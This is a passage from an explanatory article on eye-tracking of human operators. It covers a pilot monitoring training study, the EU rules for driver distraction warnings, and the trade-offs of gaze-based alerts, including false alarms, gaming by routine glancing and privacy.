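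The researchers scored how well the pilots handled each planted problem, from 1 (bad) to 4 (ideal). The average score rose from 2.80 before the training to 3.23 after it (p = 0.004), and 13 of the 19 pilots improved. Pilots who started with the harder pair of flights gained 0.68 points, while those who started with the easier pair gained 0.11. Averaging the two gains cancels out the difference in difficulty and leaves an improvement of about 0.4 points.

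But everyone had the training, so practice in the first session may have caused some or all of the improvement. The pilots also flew with the same captain both times and may have become more watchful after seeing the captain make mistakes. The second session followed almost immediately, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement would last.

Pilots handled problems better after the training, but an initial look at the recordings showed no change in their gaze. The tracker could not detect which part of a display they were looking at, so it may have missed some changes. An instructor who judged the pilots by dwell time alone might have concluded that they had not improved.

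Successful pilots seemed to adapt their gaze to the problem. They looked more at the navigation display when an altitude limit was hard to meet, and more at the primary flight display when the speed for moving the flaps mattered. Unsuccessful pilots divided their gaze between the two displays in much the same way for each problem. These patterns come from few pilots and were not tested for significance, but they led Zaal and colleagues to question whether instructors can identify and teach fixed scan patterns. Showing pilots which relevant display they neglected during a particular problem may be more useful, but the study did not test this.

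Billman, Corry and colleagues (2025) later turned the training into a web tutorial, described in *Initial Measures Show Web-Delivered Learning Module Improves Pilots' Monitoring & Anticipation*. The average score of 38 airline pilots on a multiple-choice test rose from 54% before the tutorial to 80% two days after it. The researchers did not record gaze or include a control group. They think the most important question is whether the gains carry over to a simulator.

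### Cameras that watch drivers

The most widespread gaze-based alerts are in cars. Since 7 July 2026, new cars, vans, lorries and buses in the European Union have generally needed a system that warns distracted drivers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) gives manufacturers of small series and special-purpose vehicles two more years.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) require the system to detect when a driver's gaze stays in a zone more than 30 degrees below eye level, which typically includes the lap and the gear lever. The zone excludes the windscreen and windows, with a 10-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side. Manufacturers may include parts of these excluded areas.

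| Speed | Longest look before a warning | Distance covered in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h or more | 3.5 s | 49 m at 50 km/h, 126 m at 130 km/h |
| 20 to 50 km/h | 6 s | 33 m at 20 km/h, 83 m just below 50 km/h |

The limits can be 1.5 seconds longer in difficult conditions. The warning must combine a visual signal with sound or vibration. Drivers can switch it off, but it comes back on each time they start the vehicle, according to the French government website Service-Public.

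This loop is much simpler than Schwerd and Schulte's because it does not compare what is happening on the road with what the driver has seen. A driver at 60 km/h who looks down for three seconds, up for one and down for another three may get no warning, even if the car ahead has braked. The rules also don't require a warning for a driver who stares out of a side window.

In *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023), the European Commission explains that it limited the requirements to long visual distraction because the technology was immature and experience with it was limited. The Commission plans to adopt further requirements by July 2027, which may cover repeated short glances and cognitive distraction.

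Similar rules are spreading beyond the EU. In March 2026 a UN forum adopted a regulation based on the EU one (listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2025). Another, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. These cars must monitor whether drivers keep their hands on the wheel, their eyes on the road or both. They must warn drivers who seem disengaged, and stop if the driver does not respond. According to the regulation, current monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally disengaged.

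The number of crashes the warnings prevent is unclear. The Commission estimates that distraction causes 10% to 30% of crashes in Europe, but the warnings can't prevent all of these. They can't help distracted drivers who keep their eyes on the road or take only short glances away from it. They also can't help drivers who crash with their eyes on the hazard, as some did in Victor's test-track experiment.

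The approval test doesn't measure the effect on drivers either. A test driver stares at points such as the lap, the glove box and the central screen, and the system fails if it repeatedly gives no warning for one of them. False warnings don't count in this test, although the rules require manufacturers to minimise them. By default, the test driver has no glasses, hat, mask or beard, but manufacturers must provide separate evidence that the system works for a representative range of drivers.

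### The costs of acting on gaze

False alerts can make people slower to respond to real ones, as Wickens and colleagues found with drone pilots. Some false alerts are unavoidable with gaze tracking, because a pilot who heard a colleague call out the altitude may know it without having looked. Waiting longer before each alert would reduce false alerts but would also delay useful ones.

An alert also won't go off when someone looks at a value without registering or understanding it, as de Winter's students often did with the dials. Operators who learn that the system alerts them to whatever they have overlooked may take the absence of an alert to mean that they know everything important. They would then rely on the alert as people rely on other automated aids, and might check less on their own.

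Operators may also start looking at things to satisfy the system that tracks their gaze. Schwerd and Schulte point out that most laboratory experiments, including their own, assume that operators don't know how the system works. Working pilots would be trained on it, and the researchers don't know how this would change their behaviour. A pilot could prevent every alert by glancing around the instruments at regular intervals, without thinking about what they showed. Stasch and Mack's participants shifted their gaze when the researchers scored them partly on their eye movements. If operators do the same at work, their gaze will become a poorer indicator of what they know.

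Finally, gaze tracking records people while they work. The EU rules for vehicles forbid the warning system from identifying the driver and let it keep only the data it needs to function. They also cover lorries and buses, so they protect people who drive for a living. In a cockpit or control room, an alert like Schwerd and Schulte's needs only the last value the operator looked at, so the software could delete everything else.

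Training and accident investigation require a gaze recording that somebody can review later. Removing names may not make the recording anonymous, because scanning patterns can be distinctive enough to identify a pilot. Employers could also use the recording to discipline staff. After an accident, investigators could mistake a sensible checking rate for negligence.
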